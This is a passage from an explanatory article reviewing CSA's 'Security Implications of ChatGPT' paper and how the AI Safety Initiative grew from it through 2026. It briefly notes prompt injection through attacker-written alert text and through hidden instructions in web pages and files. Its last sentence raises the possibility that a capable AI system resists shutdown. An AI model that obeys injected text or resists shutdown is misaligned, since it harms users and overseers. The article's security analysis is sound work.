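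"Security Implications of ChatGPT" presents this as a success because persistent questions led to a more precise solution. But ChatGPT's first answer was out of date. Its information ended in 2021, when Purview was a tool for cataloguing data. In April 2022, Microsoft extended the name to its products for preventing data loss, which can block uploads of sensitive files. A user who believed the first answer would have given up on the right product. One author worked at Microsoft, so they were well placed to catch this, but the beginner in the example would have found out only by looking for settings that may not exist.

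The alert-handling example uses Microsoft Sentinel, which collects security alerts from across a company and can respond to some of them automatically. A Sentinel playbook, a set of automatic steps, sends each alert to an OpenAI model, which explains the vulnerability, its possible effects and what to do about it. The security team receives this explanation with the alert. This could help a tired analyst, but an alert may contain text that an attacker wrote, which makes prompt injection possible.

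OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, the model named in the paper for this, on its own service in January 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists its retirement date on Azure as 5 July 2024, so a company that followed the advice in April 2023 had a little over fourteen months before it needed to replace the model and test the playbook again.

#### The AI-text classifier

The weakest recommendation is to identify phishing by detecting AI-written text. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" suggests looking for small inconsistencies, odd grammar and reused phrases, and links to a classifier from OpenAI. The advice to look for odd grammar conflicts with the paper's own warning that AI has removed the grammar mistakes from phishing emails.

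OpenAI had already described the limits of its classifier in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), which announced the tool's release on 31 January. In OpenAI's tests on English texts, the classifier caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, of which AI wrote 100. At those rates, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI-written emails and 81 of the others, so about three quarters of its warnings would be false. OpenAI also called it very unreliable on texts of fewer than 1,000 characters, and many phishing emails are shorter than that.

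OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy, but the Chinese edition still recommended it in November. Even a perfect classifier would have been a poor defence against email fraud, since many honest people now use AI to write their emails and people can still write fraudulent emails without it.

### Six rules for businesses

The advice to businesses is much shorter. OODA Loop reprints the English text, which has six rules:

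1. Write a policy on how employees may use ChatGPT and other AI tools, and train them in it. Use the company's existing programmes to keep personal data and other sensitive information out of the tools.
2. Let only authorised people use the tools, and require strong authentication, such as a password together with a code from a phone.
3. Encrypt the connection between users and ChatGPT.
4. Monitor use for suspicious activity, with automatic tools where possible.
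5. Encourage employees to report security problems.
6. Keep up with developments in AI security, and exchange good practice with other companies.

Most of this advice could have come from a security handbook about email written at any time in the previous twenty years. That is partly an advantage, because a company can start with the people and procedures it already has. The rule on sensitive information matters most. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message on its way to OpenAI, but it doesn't stop an employee from sending OpenAI a customer's medical history. Access control also has a gap, because an employee who is denied access at work can still open ChatGPT on a phone.

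The rules don't mention checking ChatGPT's answers, which the rest of the paper repeatedly advises. They also conflict with several of the defensive uses. An employee who asks ChatGPT to explain a configuration file, scan unpublished code or investigate an alert may have to give it the information that the first rule protects. The paper's examples avoid this problem by using public code and harmless settings, but a working security team can seldom limit itself to those.

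#### Public ChatGPT or Azure OpenAI

Using ChatGPT safely depends partly on which service a business chooses. *Security Implications of ChatGPT* describes the public ChatGPT as a prototype for learning from users, unsuited to business applications. Because OpenAI used conversations to improve its models, the paper advises against entering customer data or other sensitive information, and suggests that companies route the traffic through a proxy server, which sits between employees and the internet. It gives a similar warning about the new Bing, whose terms of use offered no guarantees and described the service as entertainment.

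"Security Implications of ChatGPT" describes Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, more favorably. A company can put the service on a private network, give each employee only the access they need, and switch the service off. Microsoft encrypts stored data, and customers can apply to manage the encryption keys themselves. Microsoft also keeps the data a customer uses for further training in the same region as the service and separate from other customers' data.

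Microsoft still kept Azure requests and answers for 30 days, and its staff could read them if the customer asked for support or if they were investigating misuse. Companies in heavily regulated industries, such as banking and pharmaceuticals, could apply for an exemption. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" raised the questions of how far such exemptions went and whether a version without content filters would be useful for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems.

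The difference soon narrowed. On 25 April 2023, the day after CSA released the paper, OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn off their chat history and stopped training on the conversations of those who did. In August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies, whose data it did not use for training by default. "Security Implications of ChatGPT" could also have mentioned OpenAI's own API, because OpenAI had stopped training on API customers' data by default on 1 March.

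*Security Implications of ChatGPT* recommends the benchmarks from Stanford's CRFM for choosing between models, but apparently expands the acronym incorrectly. The link to the benchmark paper in the Chinese edition is also wrong. It leads to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), which describes a language model they built and has no connection with the Stanford benchmarks. The intended paper was probably *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which tests models on 16 core scenarios covering six kinds of task and measures more than accuracy. The wrong link most likely comes from the English original, since translators have little reason to change a link. Like the incorrect expansion of CRFM, it looks like something a language model would invent.

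#### The promised follow-up

"Security Implications of ChatGPT" acknowledges that six rules are not enough and says that "a follow-up paper will address this subject in detail". The Chinese edition directs readers to the website of CSA's working group on AI. The conclusion also commits CSA to "a comprehensive ChatGPT usage policy" in the future.

CSA does not seem to have published a policy under that name. The closest match to the promised follow-up is probably its *AI Organizational Responsibilities* series, which began in 2024. The series covers AI in general and is mainly about who in a company should be responsible for what, so an employee unsure whether to paste a customer's letter into ChatGPT would still have to ask their employer.

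## How the paper was received and how it led to the AI Safety Initiative

Security companies welcomed *Security Implications of ChatGPT* within days, mostly by summarising it. In its weekly roundup, Tenable called the paper "nifty and free" and listed its topics. Barracuda described the attacks and defensive uses in more detail in *Weighing the cybersecurity pros and cons of ChatGPT*. Neither company mentioned trying any of the paper's prompts.

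Barracuda also made the paper's advice sound more useful than it was. It wrote that ChatGPT could help security teams use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to recognise attacks, but in the paper's example ChatGPT only explained what one of the catalogue's codes meant. It listed detecting AI-written code among the benefits, although the tool the paper recommended was OpenAI's unreliable classifier for ordinary text.

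OODA Loop, a site for security and technology executives, recommended the paper on the last day of the RSA Conference and praised its conclusion as confident and informative. It said it had vetted the paper through a conversation with Paul Kurtz, a former White House security official who, as it disclosed, sat on CSA's board. That conversation took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so it gave a reason to trust CSA in general but could not have vetted the paper.

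Few practitioners recorded their opinions of the paper. On the forum of ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, a member called Caute_cautim said it included "some good guidance". The only reply was the complaint about CSA's login. In another post, titled *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, which received no replies, the same member suggested that readers count the paper towards their CPEs, the hours of continuing education they need to keep a certificate.

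CSA spoke of the paper's "widespread popularity" in July 2023, but it gave no download figure then and shows none on the download page. It could presumably have counted downloads, since readers had to log in. The translations are better evidence of interest because chapters and volunteers worked on them, though they don't show how many people read the translated versions.

### Academic readers

Academic researchers did more testing. In *ChatGPT's Security Risks and Benefits*, published in *IEEE Access*, Charfeddine, Kammoun and colleagues (2024) tried their own prompts on GPT-3.5 between August and October 2023. Much like the CSA paper, their article covers attackers, defenders, business use and future attacks. They cite the CSA paper beside an example of remote code execution. Their reference list gives 1 August 2023 as the date of access and names only Billy Toney, one of the paper's ten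 authors.

Charfeddine and colleagues cite the CSA paper, so they knew of it, but they may have arrived at their layout independently, because attack, defence and safe use is an obvious order for the subject. When they compare their work with earlier research, they discuss four academic articles and leave out the CSA paper.

The academic researchers were more worried about attackers than CSA had been, rating most of their attack scenarios high or very high risk, while CSA had given a high rating to only one use in five. The ratings are hard to compare because the academic scenarios include ransomware and chatbots that criminals had built for hacking. The article also covers instructions hidden in web pages and files, which the CSA paper had missed.

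One of the four articles in their comparison comes close to testing CSA's advice to scan code with ChatGPT. According to Charfeddine and colleagues, Fu and colleagues used more than 190,000 functions (short pieces of a program) to compare two versions of ChatGPT with much smaller models that had extra training in finding vulnerabilities. ChatGPT did worst on every task, especially repairing the flaws. AI models have since become far better at this, but a company that followed CSA's advice in 2023 would probably have found more flaws with a specialised tool.

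### From a call for volunteers to a launch

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released the paper together with a call for help with an AI roadmap. It expected companies to adopt AI much as they had adopted cloud computing, and mostly to rent it as an online service. Reavis pointed out that a typical company already had to check the security of a handful of large cloud providers and thousands of smaller firms that sold software over the internet, and that the smaller firms were the bigger problem.

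If all those firms added AI to their products, each customer would have thousands of AI services to check as well. A shared list of security controls would let customers ask every supplier the same questions, and a certificate would let them rely on an auditor's assessment. CSA already had both for cloud services, so it proposed to extend them to AI or create new ones, with the help of its "army of industry volunteers".

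On the same day, a CSA employee quoted Reavis's argument against a pause in AI development, from his new blog post, on the organisation's forum (Theimer, 2023, *How CSA is Addressing AI and ChatGPT*). More than 1,000 technology experts had signed a letter in March asking for a moratorium. Reavis disagreed because "someone is going to cheat and attempt to gain a competitive edge". He thought generative AI was impressive, but "not 'Matrix' take-over-the-world impressive". He wanted to develop good practice for existing AI and let developers use the experience to improve the next generation.

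Cheating is a serious problem for a pause, but also for Reavis's alternative, since a developer who would break a moratorium could also ignore voluntary guidance. Guidance does have the advantage that customers can refuse to buy from a company that ignores it. This pressures developers over the products they sell, but much less over dangerous models they train and keep to themselves.

On 20 July, the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) appointed Caleb Sima, co-founder of two security start-ups, as chair of its AI Safety Initiative. In the announcement, CSA cited the paper's popularity as the basis for an "aggressive mission" to provide guidance and tools for managing AI risks. Sima was to speak at CSA's online AI summit on 2 and 3 August. CSA now gives 2 August as the paper's release date, so it may have wanted a final version ready for the summit.

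The Initiative started work before its official launch. The meeting calendar on the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page lists meetings of the technology and risk group from 30 October and the governance and compliance group from 16 November. On 12 December, the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) launched the Initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two more groups covered security controls and responsibilities within organisations. By then, over 1,500 experts had joined, more than in any earlier CSA project.

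CSA did not mention the ChatGPT paper in the December announcement, and SecurityWeek did not mention it in *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. By April 2024, however, CSA featured the paper near the top of the Initiative's page. CSA also lists the paper as a product of the Initiative, although the Initiative did not exist under that name when the paper came out.

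### What carried over and what was new

The Initiative kept the paper's four questions. They correspond to four of the six aims that CSA listed in mid-2026 on Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page:

| The paper in 2023 | The Initiative in 2026 |
|---|---|
| How attackers can use ChatGPT | How malicious actors use AI |
| How defenders can use it | Better cybersecurity through suitable uses of AI |
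| How someone can attack it | How attackers can target AI, so that developers can improve it |
| How a business can use it safely | Usage guidelines tied to existing security and governance frameworks |
| No equivalent | Challenges from the next generation of AI |
| Only brief remarks | Ethics and issues unique to AI |

CSA also followed its usual practice of promising free guidance for customers of all sizes and letting anyone join a working group, even just to listen. In Vizard's early 2024 interview, *AI Leadership Insights AI Safety Initiative*, Reavis described a meeting with Singapore's cybersecurity agency. Like most of CSA's audience, the officials wanted to know how to use other people's models securely, because they did not expect their country to produce its own OpenAI or Google.

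OpenAI, the subject of the paper, became a partner in writing the guidance. The Initiative's leadership council includes people from all five companies, who can explain how their models work and what protections are practical. CSA wanted "a healthy degree of industry self-regulation" alongside government programmes. But the companies also have an interest in standards that their own products can meet, so customers have to trust them not to make the standards too easy.

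Governments also joined, including the United States through CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency. Reavis told Vizard that the leading AI developers were more open to regulation than he remembered cloud providers being in their early days. He thought the developers did not want sole responsibility for decisions that could change the world.

The other new element was preparation for what CSA called "much more powerful AI systems", whereas the paper had dealt with a chatbot that people could already use. The Initiative was to produce safeguards for current systems that would also help with later ones. By early 2024, Reavis had become more concerned about those later systems and expected AI to grow more powerful "maybe a lot sooner than we think", but he still preferred guardrails to a pause.

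### Security and safety

Despite its name, the AI Safety Initiative began with security. In a Cloud Security Alliance blog post, a co-chair of two of the working groups distinguished safety from security. The co-chair wrote that the first publications would focus on AI security and that the Initiative would cover both in the long run.

In CSA's work, security mostly means protecting AI systems and their data from attackers, and protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. Safety also includes harm that a system causes when nobody has attacked it. In his interview with Reavis, Vizard said that a flaw in the software around a model is a security problem, but that a property company could also use a secure model to discriminate against whole neighbourhoods. Reavis agreed that CSA needed separate working groups for such different problems.

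CSA does not always distinguish between safety and security. When it appointed Sima, he said that the cybersecurity industry's priority was safety. In the narrower meanings of these words, *Security Implications of ChatGPT* is almost entirely about security. Its warnings about wrong answers come closest to safety, since ChatGPT can mislead a user without an attacker being involved.

### Did the paper cause the Initiative?

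CSA's July statement is direct evidence that the paper mattered. But the paper's popularity cannot be why CSA decided to work on AI, because CSA asked for volunteers and proposed new controls and certificates on the day it released the paper, when hardly anyone outside the organisation had read it.

CSA had other reasons to act. In the July announcement, Reavis called AI "the hottest boardroom topic today". According to Tenable, the White House met the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the week after the RSA Conference and announced $140 million for AI research institutes. That same week, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

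Governments added to the pressure before the December launch. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, Britain held an international AI safety summit two days later, and European negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act days before CSA's announcement. When Reavis explained the Initiative to Vizard, he talked about the rapid spread of generative AI and the work of governments but did not mention the paper.

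CSA would therefore probably have started an AI programme even if few people had read the paper. The paper's popularity made it easier to recruit volunteers and gave CSA something to show potential partners. It does much less to explain why five competing developers and a US government agency joined, since all of them were already under pressure to show that they took the risks of AI seriously.

### The Initiative by 2026

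At the beginning of 2024, Reavis expected a "fully baked certification program" within a year, but CSA did not release the list of controls for it, *AI Controls Matrix v1*, until July 2025. The matrix adapts CSA's older catalogue for cloud services. It has 243 control objectives, which are statements of what an organisation should achieve, compared with the six rules for businesses in the ChatGPT paper.

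The next version, in June 2026, raised the number to 247. The more important change was the accompanying material for assessments and audits, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Bregkou, who had also worked on the ChatGPT paper, explained in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) that the update also has a separate section on model security.

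The matrix is the basis of STAR for AI, an extension of CSA's registry for cloud providers. A company can use it to show customers how its AI services measure up, as Reavis had proposed in April 2023. In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said the Initiative's products included a STAR for AI certificate for organisations, a certificate for individuals and over 30 research papers.

In the same announcement, CSA moved this work into a new non-profit, the CSAI Foundation, which focuses mainly on identifying AI agents, deciding what they may do and monitoring them. CSA had concluded that "guidance alone is not enough for the agentic era" (*Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, 2026). The foundation plans to track agents in actual use and to certify the agents themselves.

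With money from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, the foundation is also extending the AI Controls Matrix to catastrophic risks, including the loss of human oversight, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). In August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said that experts would review the new controls and that auditors would then try them out on real AI systems and organisations. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company has a way to shut an AI system down, but it is much harder to check whether a very capable system would let the company use it.
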